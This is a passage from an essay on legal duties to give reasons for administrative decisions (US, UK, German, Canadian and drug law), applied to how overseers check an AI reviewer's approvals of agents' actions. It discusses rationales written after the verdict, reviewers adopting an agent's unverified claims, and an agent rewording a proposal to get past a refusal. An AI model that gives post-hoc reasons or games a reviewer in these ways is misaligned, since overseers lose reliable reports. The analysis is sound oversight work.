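- its explanation runs counter to the evidence it had;
- its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

All nine justices agreed that NHTSA had overlooked the obvious response if people would detach the belts, which was to require airbags. NHTSA still considered airbags effective, but its published statement did not discuss requiring them. In court, the lawyers defending the decision argued that airbags were difficult to fit in small cars and that the public might be hostile to them. The Court refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself.

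The justices split five to four over the belts. The majority thought that NHTSA had overlooked the effect of inertia. A driver has to fasten an ordinary belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Between 20 and 50 per cent of motorists wore belts at least occasionally, so the rule might well have raised use. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, found NHTSA's explanation adequate and added that a new administration may reasonably weigh costs and benefits differently from the last one. NHTSA had discussed belt use at length and reached a more pessimistic conclusion than the majority did, so the dissent shows how hard it is to separate an important omission from an argument that the judges find persuasive.

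The Court also limited this duty. An agency need not discuss every conceivable alternative, and the agency had to consider airbags because the existing rule already allowed them. An agency may also act on uncertain evidence, as long as it explains why it is acting instead of just citing "substantial uncertainty". And a court will uphold an explanation that is less than clear if it can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning.

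A judge can apply most of this test using only the explanation and the record, and an overseer could do the same with an AI reviewer's rationale. The test works partly because an official who writes three careful pages about an alternative has probably thought about it. A language model can write those pages without effort, so a complete discussion in its rationale is much weaker evidence of careful thought than an official's would be, though an omission is still a bad sign.

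### Reasons that come late

Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) lets some immigrants who came to the United States illegally as children apply for a two-year postponement of deportation. Recipients are also eligible for work permits and certain federal benefits. About 700,000 people had used the programme by September 2017, when the Attorney General advised the Department of Homeland Security that it was unlawful. Acting Secretary Elaine Duke ended the programme the next day.

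Several courts found Duke's explanation inadequate, and one gave the department 90 days to issue a fuller one. Kirstjen Nielsen, who was Secretary by then, could either elaborate on Duke's reasons or make a new decision for new reasons. She left Duke's decision in place and wrote a memorandum defending it, which included several justifications Duke had not given.

In the Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), five justices refused to consider new justifications that the department offered nine months after its decision. The majority reasoned that holding agencies to the reasons they gave when they acted keeps them accountable to the public, gives people confidence that those reasons are not just convenient positions for a lawsuit, and spares courts from reviewing reasons that keep changing.

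That left Duke's own memorandum. The legal objection to the programme concerned the benefits, and Duke could have ended those while keeping the postponement of deportation. The memorandum had the same defect as NHTSA's statement because it did not discuss this option. It also failed to consider how far people had come to rely on the programme.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought that Nielsen's memorandum was a reasonable explanation and that the Court should have judged the decision on it, according to a Federalist Society summary. His objection has some force, because Nielsen was the head of the department, not a lawyer writing a brief, and could have put the same arguments into a new decision. But a new decision would have required the department to reconsider the programme, including the option of keeping part of it, while defending the existing decision let Nielsen start from the conclusion.

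Asking an AI reviewer to justify an old approval creates the same problem, because the model only has to find arguments for a verdict that is already fixed. If the overseers want fresh reasons, they should have the reviewer reconsider the original proposal without telling it the earlier verdict.

### What happens to the decision

A court that rejects an agency's reasons usually sends the matter back to the agency (a remand) instead of making the decision itself. It may also cancel the agency's decision in the meantime (vacating it). The Congressional Research Service's overview lists remand and invalidation as the typical results of an inadequate explanation.

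The appeals court in Washington sometimes sends a decision back to the agency without cancelling it. In *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), a company objected to the annual fees that the nuclear regulator charged it. The judges found the regulator's explanation inadequate but left the fees in force. They weighed how serious the defect was, and so how likely the regulator was to repair it, against the disruption that cancelling would cause, which included refunding money that the regulator might never recover. Judge Raymond Randolph argued a year later that the APA does not allow this practice, because it tells courts to set unlawful decisions aside. That is the more natural reading of the text. The practical case for leaving a decision in force is strongest when the agency probably had a good reason and failed to state it.

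A remand can change the outcome. The SEC reached the same result again, but the Transportation Department reversed its decision after *State Farm*. According to a Justice Department brief, the Transportation Department adopted a rule requiring automatic protection in all new cars, phased in from September 1986. These cases are famous, so they are weak evidence of how often agencies change their decisions after a remand.

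A remand also works only if the agency still has something to decide. In the Memphis case, the Supreme Court had halted construction before it ruled, and the trees were still standing when the case went back. An organisation that wanted a similar remedy for an AI reviewer's approvals would have to delay the riskiest actions, or keep them reversible, long enough for someone to read the reasons.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

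*United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned the maximum rates the Secretary of Agriculture had set for livestock sellers at the Kansas City stockyards. The trial court let the sellers question the Secretary under oath about how carefully he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court disapproved, reasoning that nobody may question judges about how they reached a decision and that officials who decide cases deserve the same respect.

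Under *Overton Park*, if an agency gave its reasons when it decided, a court may look into the officials' thinking only after "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Otherwise the court checks whether the agency gave the reason at the time and whether the record supports it, but not whether the reason motivated the officials.

US courts reviewing an agency's decision care more about whether the agency can defend it publicly, on grounds that Congress allowed, than about whether its stated reasons were the real ones. If the Comptroller had refused the Hartsville bank out of dislike for an applicant, but had written that the town did not need another bank, the refusal would probably have survived as long as the figures supported that finding and no evidence of the dislike came out. A lender that did something similar would break the law, because US credit rules require the reasons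 to describe the factors that the lender actually considered. The CJEU likewise requires companies to explain the principles they "actually applied".

Courts have good reasons for this restraint. Officials who expected to testify about every decision would have less time to make decisions. An agency's decision also often draws on the work of dozens of people with different motives, so it may have no single real reason. Neither argument applies well to an AI reviewer, because it is one system and its overseers can run it again on an altered proposal without taking up an official's time.

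*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the main exception. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said he was adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Documents and testimony showed that Ross began working to add the question about a week after taking office. His staff then looked for an agency that would request it, and approached other agencies before the Justice Department agreed.

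The justices held that the decision was within the Secretary's discretion and supported by the evidence. Five of them nevertheless sent it back because the voting rights reason "seems to have been contrived". The government dropped the question a few weeks later. Justice Clarence Thomas objected that the Court had never struck down an agency's decision merely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason.

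The exception is narrow. The Court said that judges will not reject a decision just because the agency had unstated reasons as well as its stated ones. The published explanation would have passed on its own, and the challengers succeeded because they obtained material from outside the original record, which courts seldom allow.

### Rules that a language model drafts

Federal agencies have begun to consider using language models to write rules and the reasons for them. In 2025 the *Washington Post* obtained a plan by the U.S. DOGE Service, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, to repeal half of all federal regulations by January 2026 with the help of AI. DOGE staff also built SweetREX, an AI tool for finding passages in regulations that no statute requires. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* quotes a press report that the Department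 of Transportation has planned to use Google's Gemini to draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". The article was part of a 2026 symposium on the *Yale Journal on Regulation* blog, where lawyers and scholars disagreed about how much of this the APA allows.

Courts faced a similar question about computer models long before language models existed. In *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), the appeals court in Washington upheld limits on sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had set them with the help of a computer model that forecast how electricity companies would respond. The judges wanted agencies that use such models to disclose their assumptions and admit uncertainties, and said responsibility for the policy had to remain "with the agency rather than the computer". In this and other cases, courts have required agencies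 to explain a model's assumptions and method, know its limits, and defend any part that challengers attack.

Ascher and Lewis, of the legal policy group Governing for Impact, apply this duty to language models. An agency would have to explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the output and why it considers the results reliable. They also argue that the APA requires officials to deliberate. DOGE's plan allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment. In their view, an agency that approved a model's output on that basis would have abandoned its duty to think and would risk a finding that its reasons were contrived. They concede that such extreme rubber-stamping may be unrealistic.

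Their argument about method has better support in existing law than their argument about deliberation, although it does not fit every use of a model. An agency has to defend a forecast it relies on because the forecast is evidence, but no court requires an agency to defend the software it used to draft a paragraph. The duty would clearly apply if the model had chosen the policy or summarised 50,000 comments that no official read. The argument about deliberation is attractive, but it conflicts with *Morgan*, and challengers can rarely find out how long an official spent on a draft. In DOGE's case the numbers are known only because somebody leaked them.

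The law professor Cary Coglianese also quotes the sentence about the agency and the computer, but draws a different lesson from it. His *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law* treats validation, which means showing that a tool performs as intended, as the main requirement. He argues that an agency that has validated a tool has exercised its responsibility, and that almost nothing in administrative law forbids it to rely on the result. He considers it arbitrary for an agency to deliberately refuse to use a tool that is demonstrably better than people at a task.

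This works for tasks that an agency repeats many times, because it can compare the tool's answers with known results, but not for most policy questions. Coglianese asked ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its ozone limit, and the model confidently recommended lowering it from 70 to 60 parts per billion. The EPA could not lawfully adopt the new limit on that basis. It sets only one national standard for each pollutant, so nobody can measure how often the model gets such questions right. Officials would have to study the health effects and compare alternatives much as they do now.

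By this reasoning, an AI reviewer is easier to defend than an AI-written ozone rule, because it judges many similar proposals and its overseers can check a sample of its approvals and count the mistakes. This works only for the kinds of proposal that come up often. Approving the shutdown of a company's main database may be as much a one-off as setting the ozone limit.

Validating a tool would also not replace explaining the decision. Even if an agency proved that a tool was right 99 times out of 100, a person harmed by the remaining decision would still be entitled to reasons that the record supports.

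In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity see more room for AI, because courts review the final rule. If the agency has weighed the evidence, answered the important comments and explained itself coherently in that rule, a judge is unlikely to ask how it used AI, unless something else makes the judge suspicious. Agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise comments. However, Jones and Ünel see a risk when staff ask a model to justify its own proposal, because staff may be unable to confirm that the answer reflects how the model arrived at the proposal. They think an agency is safer if the model lists three options with their advantages and disadvantages and officials choose one.

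Of the three accounts, this one seems to predict most accurately what courts will do. The rule against probing officials' minds protects an official who relied too heavily on a model just as it protects one who relied on a human assistant. The rule may also let the agencies with the most careless methods escape notice if their final text is polished enough.

In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude suggest that judges should scrutinise an agency's use of AI more closely when Congress has left the agency to make many value judgments, when the model did substantive work instead of finding or summarising documents, and when the subject affects people's rights or safety. These factors are a sensible way to decide which cases deserve closer review, but a judge can apply the second only if the agency discloses what the model did.

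The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* makes a more basic objection. *State Farm* forbids agencies to rely on factors that Congress did not intend them to consider, and an agency cannot know which factors influenced a language model. People can also hide improper motives, but courts tolerate this because government cannot do without people, and because oaths of office, whistleblower protections and freedom of information laws encourage honesty. These safeguards do not apply to language models, and agencies can manage without using them.

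The comparison leaves out that staff can change one detail, such as an applicant's sex, and run the model again, which they cannot do with a colleague. These tests find only the factors that someone thinks to test, so they do not refute the objection, but they provide evidence that courts lack about human decision-makers.

None of this is possible unless somebody keeps the model's instructions and outputs and the affected person can get them. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) contains advice on access to records that could help in individual cases. The Conference, a federal body that proposes improvements to agency procedure, adopted the advice in January and published it in February. It urges agencies to let people involved in hearings inspect unprivileged material in the agency's files. It also suggests that agencies explain decisions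 by email instead of making people file a formal request for information. If an agency used a model to help refuse someone benefits, the applicant could cite this advice when asking for the model's output. But the advice is not binding, and it does not cover rulemaking, which the plans for Gemini concern.

### Whether the duty will last

In *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (January 2026), the administrative law professor Richard Pierce warned that the Supreme Court could weaken the whole system for testing agencies' reasons. He argued that the six justices appointed by Republican presidents emphasise the literal text of statutes, and the APA's text requires little. An agency must announce a proposed rule, let the public comment, and publish a "concise general statement" of the final rule's basis and purpose. Justice Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in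 2008 that the text did not support a related duty to disclose the studies behind a proposed rule.

The APA also does not define "arbitrary" or "capricious", so Pierce looks at what the words meant to the Supreme Court when Congress passed the Act. The most recent relevant decision at that time was *Pacific States Box & Basket Co. v. White* (1935), about an Oregon rule on berry containers. The Court required no findings, evidence or explanation from the agency, and upheld the rule because the agency's lawyers could suggest a plausible justification.

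If the Court returned to that test, it would have to accept the kind of argument it rejected in *State Farm*, because the lawyers' reasons for not requiring airbags were at least plausible. Language models would make the test almost impossible to fail, since they can suggest a plausible justification for nearly any rule.

Textualists can answer Pierce's historical argument by pointing out that *Pacific States* was a constitutional challenge to a state regulation, and that *Chenery*, decided three years before Congress passed the APA, had already confined a federal agency to the grounds it gave for its decision. Congress may well have legislated with *Chenery* in mind. *Chenery* supports the rule against later reasons better than it supports the list of failures in *State Farm*, so the Court could keep the rule and relax the list.

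Pierce hopes the duty survives. New presidents increasingly try to reverse their predecessors' policies, and Pierce argues that the country would suffer if policy swung that far every four or eight years. Requiring agencies to support each change with evidence slows these reversals. The Court's recent decisions give little sign that it is about to abandon the duty. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it suspended an air pollution rule because the EPA had probably not answered an important comment properly. In 2025 it unanimously relied on the related duty to explain a change of position.

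Presidential decisions may be the more immediate gap. President Trump has made many major decisions himself instead of leaving them to agencies, and Pierce cites a count of 137 statutes that give presidents such powers. The APA does not apply to the President, so a court reviewing one of these decisions could not use it to demand an explanation, whether a person or a language model had drafted the order.

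## When an approval needs reasons

Courts reviewing US agencies apply much the same test to approvals and refusals. When the Supreme Court reviewed the approval of the Memphis highway, it wanted to know the basis for the decision, just as it would have for a refusal. But courts review a decision only when somebody sues, and most duties to give reasons without a lawsuit apply only to refusals.

### Where a yes needs no explanation

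Under Regulation B, a lender must tell a successful applicant about the approval but need not give reasons for it. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* lets the lender omit the notice if the applicant was expected to ask about the outcome but has not done so within 30 days of applying. The lender may then treat the approved application as withdrawn.

US agencies have a similar rule. Section 555(e) of the Administrative Procedure Act requires prompt notice when an agency denies a written request "in whole or in part". The notice must briefly state the grounds, unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. An agency that grants only part of a request must therefore explain why it denied the rest, but the section requires no notice or explanation when the agency grants a request in full.

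A person harmed by somebody else's licence can still challenge it in court. The default time limit is six years, according to the Congressional Research Service, although many statutes set a shorter one. Agencies must state findings and reasons for approvals in the small share of cases they decide after a formal, trial-like hearing. In other cases, an agency may not have to explain an approval until a lawsuit forces it to.

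Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as published by the federal justice ministry, requires an authority to state the main factual and legal grounds for a written decision (Section 39(1)). Section 39(2) exempts the authority from this duty to the extent that it grants an application and does not interfere with anyone else's rights. For example, a city that grants a café's application to put tables on the pavement need not explain why, unless the tables interfere with a neighbour's right of access.

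The same section exempts decisions that an authority issues in large numbers or with automatic equipment, if the individual case does not call for reasons. Automation can therefore remove a duty to give reasons in Germany, whereas the use of an algorithm creates a duty to explain in France. The German exemption is limited, however, because section 35a allows fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or room for judgment. This excludes most of the work that anyone would give to a language model, since the rules must already determine the outcome.

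In German law, an application can be approved without a decision, in which case there are no reasons to give. Under section 42a, a statute may provide that an application counts as approved once a deadline has passed, normally three months.

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses software that can approve part of a visitor visa application but cannot refuse an application or recommend refusal. Since 2018 it has used data analysis to sort online applications from China and India, and in January 2022 it added a model for all other countries. According to IRCC's briefing note *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, the models also automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications. An officer then decides whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision.

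Eligibility for a visitor visa mostly concerns whether the person can pay for the trip and will leave afterwards. Admissibility includes security, criminal record and health. The software may therefore approve eligibility, where a mistake is less likely to hurt other people, but an officer has to approve admissibility.

The department trains its officers that a missing automated approval is not a recommendation to refuse, according to a statement to Parliament on openparliament.ca (2024). This precaution is sensible, but an officer who knows that the software approves easy files can still infer that the others were not easy. Applicants cannot find out what made a file easy. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the department keeps the rules internal to prevent fraud and routinely checks that the results agree with those of a full human review.

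Texas and Arizona have drawn a similar line in health insurance. In prior authorisation, an insurer decides before a treatment whether to pay for it. A 2025 Texas law forbids companies that review these requests from letting an automated system make an adverse determination, even in part. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to individually review every denial for lack of medical necessity. Neither law stops software from approving a request by itself.

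California's SB 1120, in force since 2025, is less clear on this point. Under it, AI tools may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, and only a licensed professional may determine medical necessity. Read alone, the second rule would cover approvals too, but it refers back to a rule about who may deny or modify a request. The law also requires the tool to consider the patient's own clinical history and to be open to inspection, including when it approves care.

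Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, adopted the same division for its WISeR pilot, which began in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to examine requests for certain treatments that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations. Software may clear a request, but only a licensed clinician may decide that one does not meet Medicare's criteria. The companies earn a share of the spending they avert, which gives them a motive to refuse valid requests, and the pilot requires a human check on every refusal.

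Another good reason to treat medical approvals lightly is that a doctor has already examined the patient and asked for the treatment, so approving it follows the doctor's judgment while refusing it overrides that judgment. A patient can still suffer from an unnecessary operation that software approved, but the doctor who ordered it remains responsible.

### An approval that other people had to live with

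English planning law long followed the same pattern. A council that refuses permission to build must give full reasons, because the applicant can appeal. Neighbours cannot appeal against a grant, and until 2003 no legislation required councils to explain one. Councils then had to publish a summary of their reasons, because residents who had taken part in a decision resented not being told why it was made. The government abolished this duty in June 2013, arguing that the reports of planning officers, the council's professional staff, usually explained a decision better than the summary did.

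The UK Supreme Court considered this gap in *Dover District Council v CPRE Kent* (2017). A developer wanted to build 521 homes and a 90-apartment retirement village in a valley west of Dover, inside a protected landscape known as an Area of Outstanding Natural Beauty. It also planned a hotel, a conference centre and 31 more homes on a nearby hill, and offered £5 million to restore historic sites. National policy allowed major development in such a landscape only in exceptional circumstances and in the public interest.

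The council's officers wrote a report of about 135 pages. They thought the harm to the valley would be significant but made a "finely balanced" recommendation to approve the scheme on conditions. The developer could build only 365 homes in the valley, would have to leave the most exposed slope empty, and would have to start the hotel before one of the housing phases. The council's economic advisers thought the smaller scheme would still pay for the promised benefits. The developer's consultants replied that it would turn a land value of £5.85 million into a loss of £3.03 million.

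The planning committee, made up of elected councillors, met on 13 June 2013 and voted for all 521 homes after more than two hours. According to the minutes, three members feared that fewer homes "could jeopardise the viability of the scheme" and believed that "effective screening" would limit the harm to the landscape. The council issued the permission in April 2015. The document had more than 50 pages and 183 conditions but no statement of reasons. The agreement with the developer did not require the hotel to be built.

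CPRE Kent, a group that campaigns to protect the countryside, went to court. The council had clearly broken one specific rule. Under regulations derived from EU law, a council that approves a project likely to have significant effects on the environment must publish:

- the decision and its conditions;
- the main reasons and considerations behind it;
- where necessary, the main measures to avoid, reduce or offset serious harm;
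- information on how to challenge the decision.

The lists for automated refusals include nothing like the measures against harm. A rejected borrower has no use for that information, but people who have to live with an approval probably care about it more than any other item.

The council argued that the court should only declare the breach, and that the council could give its reasons afterwards. In an earlier case, the Court of Appeal had left a permission in force and ordered the council to publish its reasons. But the committee in that case had followed its officers' recommendation, so anyone could infer its reasons from their report. The Dover committee had rejected part of its officers' advice, and in more than two years after issuing the permission the council had not tried to write down the committee's reasons. German law is more lenient, since section 45 lets an authority add missing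 reasons until the end of the last court stage that examines the facts.

The minutes did not supply the missing reasons either. They recorded the views of three members, which were not necessarily those of the majority. Even if they were, nothing explained why the committee preferred the advice of the developer's consultants to that of its own advisers, or why it dropped the requirement about the hotel. The officers had also warned that planting trees as a screen would be "largely ineffective", and the members did not say why they disagreed. The UK Supreme Court therefore upheld the Court of Appeal's order cancelling the permission.

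The regulations were enough to decide the case, but the judges also considered when the common law requires a council to explain an approval. They found no general duty, but a council will typically have to give reasons when it approves a project against substantial public opposition and its officers' advice, and the project departs sharply from the development plan or another important policy. Such an approval needs a public explanation because of its immediate effects and because it may influence how the council applies the policy to later applicants.

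A council's reasons can be short and need to deal only with the main disputed issues, but they must not leave "genuine as opposed to forensic doubt" about what it decided and why. A committee that accepts its officers' recommendation may not have to add reasons of its own.

Bell (2018), in *Dover DC v CPRE Kent*, analysed the several layers of rules on reasons in planning law. In an article on an earlier stage of the litigation, Bell had questioned the justification for limiting the duty, and the judges conceded that their approach was open to this criticism and to the criticism that it was uncertain. They answered that ministers had chosen which decisions needed formal reasons, and that judges should fill gaps only where the case for reasons was particularly strong. That limit comes from the respective roles of ministers and judges, so it does not apply to an organisation that writes its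 own rules for an AI reviewer, which could require reasons more widely.

Since 2014, a council officer in England who grants a permission or licence alone, under delegated powers, has had to record the reasons and any alternatives considered and rejected. An AI reviewer is more like that officer than like a committee, because it exercises delegated power and does not discuss its decisions in a public meeting.

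### Findings before a drug can be sold

Some statutes require an authority to make certain findings before it may approve an application. American drug law originally had the opposite rule and later adopted this one. Under a 1938 Act, a company's application to sell a new drug took effect after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) intervened, much like a deemed approval in Germany today. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. During the delay, doctors in other countries found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Thousands of children were affected worldwide, but few in the United States.

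Congress changed the law in 1962. Since then, no new drug has been allowed on the market until the FDA approves it, and the company has had to prove that the drug works as well as that it is safe. The statute now lists seven grounds for refusal:

1. the company did not test the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods;
2. the tests show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe;
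3. the manufacturing is not good enough to ensure the drug's quality;
4. the FDA has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe;
5. there is no substantial evidence that the drug works;
6. the company has not supplied the required patent information;
7. the label is false or misleading.

The FDA may approve a drug only if it finds that none of these seven grounds applies, but it can refuse on any one of them. Suppose the trials of a new painkiller show that it works, the factory passes inspection, and the label is accurate, but the company never tested the drug on people with kidney disease, who would often take it. The FDA can refuse on that ground alone, without resolving any doubts about the other six.

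Drug law also reverses the usual rule about who learns the reasons. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must publish its file on the approval within 30 days. The file includes a summary of each review group's conclusions, any important disagreements, and how the FDA resolved them. Refusal letters traditionally went only to the company. In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of them, mostly for products it had since approved.

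A company that receives a refusal already knows its own data and mainly needs to learn what is missing. Patients never applied, yet they bear the risk if an approval is a mistake.

### Who takes the risk when an AI reviewer approves

These laws suggest that an approval needs reasons when it can harm people who did not ask for it, unless something else already shows them why it was given. The German exemption does not cover approvals that affect other people's rights, and the *Dover* judges considered whether there was public controversy and whether any document explained the vote. Regulation B requires no reasons for approving credit, which fits because a loan mainly puts the lender's own money at risk, though imperfectly, since reckless lending can also harm borrowers and sometimes whole economies.

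For an AI reviewer, this principle reverses the usual pattern, so approvals need reasons more than refusals do. The applicant is another AI system, which has no rights at stake, and a refusal generally causes some delay. An approval can affect customers whose records the system deletes, people it pays by mistake or users of the software it changes. Unlike the residents near Dover, these people have no meeting to speak at, so overseers have to read the reasons on their behalf.

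The principle also seems to call for reasons when an agent proposes to delete the company's own old backups. No outsider is affected, but the company is in much the same position as the residents, because it did not write the proposal and loses the data if the reviewer is wrong. Correcting a spelling mistake in an internal draft carries almost no risk for anyone, so requiring a paragraph of reasons would only give the overseers more to read.

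An AI reviewer also cannot rely on others' reasons as easily as a planning committee can. The committee's officers were professionals who did not profit from the development, whereas an AI reviewer that adopts the proposal's reasoning adopts the applicant's own case. The Dover committee made this mistake when it followed the developer's consultants without explaining why its own advisers were wrong. The reviewer of the backup deletion made a similar mistake when it approved the request because the agent reported that a senior engineer had agreed.

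The medical laws support the same conclusion. Insurers save money by refusing, so the laws require a person to be responsible for each refusal. A company that uses AI agents gains from approvals, because frequent refusals slow the agents down. By the same reasoning, a person should confirm approvals and the software should be free to refuse. Having a person confirm every approval would remove the advantage of an AI reviewer, but a company could require it for the few proposals that could seriously harm outsiders or could not be undone.

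Approvals also tend to be harder to reverse, sometimes by law. Under the German Act, in the English translation held by UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, an authority may withdraw an unlawful refusal at any time. An unlawful approval has more protection because the recipient may already have spent the money, but not if they obtained it by deception or with substantially incorrect information. An organisation could adopt a similar rule for its agents, so that an approval lapses if the proposal turns out to have misstated a fact.

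Reasons for a refusal can help a rejected borrower succeed next time, but giving them to an AI agent might even be a drawback. An agent that learns which sentence led to a refusal may fix the underlying problem or just reword the sentence. The reviewer can return a short refusal and keep the full reasons for the overseers.

### One fact for a refusal, nine for an approval

Even where the law requires reasons for an approval, they are harder to give than reasons for a refusal. The difference is easiest to see in a simple rule system. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) studies how language models explain refusals by such systems, including Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. Cedar has permit rules and forbid rules, and a request passes only if at least one permit rule matches it and no forbid rule does.

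We can compare the two verdicts by finding a sufficient reason for each, as in the phone contract example, where two facts were enough for the refusal. Suppose the company that keeps backups has eight forbid rules and one permit rule, which allows deleting files older than 90 days. The table lists the fact that an approval needs for each rule. In the earlier example, the reviewer wrote only that the files were past the limit and that no running program used them.

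| Rule | Fact needed for an approval | In the rationale? |
|---|---|---|
| Permit: the files are older than 90 days | they are older | yes |
| Forbid: a running program uses them | none does | yes |
| Forbid: a court case requires the company to keep them | none does | no |
| Forbid: they are the only copy | another copy exists | no |
| Forbid: an open security investigation needs them | none does | no |
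| Forbid: they belong to another team | they do not | no |
| Forbid: they contain tax records that the law protects | they contain none | no |
| Forbid: a customer has paid for longer storage | none has | no |
| Forbid: a planned repair will use them | none will | no |

A refusal is easy to justify because a single fact can be enough. If a court case requires the company to keep the files, the request fails regardless of their age or the other rules. The fact that the files are only 30 days old is also enough, because no other permit rule could let the request through.

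For an approval, one can count the facts that any sufficient reason must contain.

1. It must contain the age of the files. If it left the age open, the files might be 30 days old. The only permit rule would then not match, and the system would refuse.
2. It must contain at least one fact for each forbid rule. Suppose it said nothing about court cases. Every fact in it could then be true while a court case required the company to keep the files, and the system would refuse. The same argument works for each of the other seven rules.
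3. None of these facts can do two jobs, because no two of the nine rules depend on the same fact. The reason therefore contains at least 1 + 8 = 9 facts.
4. Nine are also enough here, because each rule depends on a single fact. Once all nine are fixed, the permit rule matches, no forbid rule does, and nothing else can change the verdict.

An approval needs at least 1 + *n* facts when there are *n* forbid rules of this kind, so each new rule adds at least one. The reviewer's rationale contained two of the nine facts needed. Both were true and relevant, but they would also have been true of files that a court had ordered the company to keep.

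The result depends on how the rules are built. A forbid rule may apply only if two conditions hold, for example that the files contain customer data and that no other copy exists. A refusal under that rule has to cite both conditions, but an approval has to show only that one of them fails. If the forbid rules do not share facts, the approval still needs a separate fact for each rule.

In a system with many permit rules and no forbid rules, approvals are easier to justify than refusals. If people can qualify for a bus pass through age, disability or low income, one of these facts justifies an approval, but justifying a refusal requires showing that the person fails on all three. An AI reviewer's approvals are hard to justify because safety policies consist largely of prohibitions, and the reviewer has to show that the action violates none of them.

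An approval is easier to justify when one fact satisfies several rules. Suppose the company keeps deleted files recoverable for 30 days by moving them to a separate store, and decides that seven of the eight forbid rules apply only to permanent deletion. The rule about running programs still applies in full, because a program would fail as soon as its files moved. The approval now needs only three facts: how old the files are, that they can be recovered, and that no program is using them. Making an action reversible therefore shortens the explanation as well as limiting the damage from a mistake.

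### Whether a list of passed checks is enough

An ordinary program could check these nine facts, printing one line per rule with the result and the data behind it. The overseers would not have to judge any prose, and they could rerun any check they doubted. For the backup policy, this solves the problem, and it is better than a rationale from a language model because a missing line shows that the program did not run that check. If a model's rationale leaves out a rule, the overseers can't tell whether the model found nothing wrong or never looked.

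The solution works only if the rules are complete and each has a definite answer. In that case, the company hardly needs an AI reviewer, since the program that prints the list can also give the verdict. Companies use language models as reviewers mostly for proposals that do not meet these conditions. For example, an agent may propose moving a hospital's appointment system to a new database over a weekend, and the reviewer has to decide whether the plan is safe.

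No fixed list of checks can guarantee that the agent's plan is safe. The reviewer can confirm that the agent copied the data, tested the new system and told the staff, but the plan might still fail because the clocks change that Sunday, or because a clinic prints its lists from the old database on Saturday night. Each possibility is another forbid rule that nobody wrote down, so the number *n* in the calculation is unknown. A refusal is still as easy as before, because the reviewer needs to find only one such problem.

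If a reviewer writes that it knows of no other danger, it is describing its own knowledge, and the value of that statement depends on how hard it looked. Unlike a sentence saying that the plan is safe, a list of what it examined at least lets an overseer notice that the reviewer did not consider the clinics.

Legislators face the same difficulty when they require a finding on an open question. The Atomic Energy Act requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, but nobody can list every way a reactor could fail. The drug statute partly replaces the open question of whether a drug is safe with the question of whether the company tested it by all reasonably applicable methods, which an official can answer. This makes the approval easier to explain, but it can still be wrong. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx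 in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

The *Dover* standard offers another way to make an open question manageable. The committee had to deal with the main issues in dispute, rather than explain why every imaginable objection to the development was wrong. The list of issues in a dispute is finite because other people have already looked for problems. In this case, officers and objectors had questioned the trees, the hotel and the number of homes.

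Nobody does this for an AI reviewer unless the organisation arranges it. Before the review, the organisation could ask a person, or a separate model that did not write the proposal, to list what might go wrong, and then require the reviewer to answer each point with evidence. For the hospital, that list might include the clinics and the clocks, or it might miss both, particularly if the second model resembles the first and overlooks the same things. The approval would still rest on a list made to find faults, which is a better basis than the agent's own account of its plan.

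## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

An approval that answers a list of objections is only as reliable as the answers, which the AI reviewer writes itself. If it writes that another copy of the backup files exists, an overseer can check the storage logs, but they can't show whether that fact influenced the approval. This matters legally for some decisions, because US credit rules and the GDPR require the actual reasons. A company that lets a language model decide on loans or phone contracts must follow these rules, and the cheapest way to get reasons is to ask the model.

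### Reasons written before, with or after the verdict

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Text can therefore influence only what comes after it.

If the instructions ask for the verdict first, the word "approved" is already in the text when the model starts writing its reasons, so the most likely continuation is one that supports approval. The proposal is still in the text too, and the model may draw on the same passages it used to reach the verdict or on different ones.

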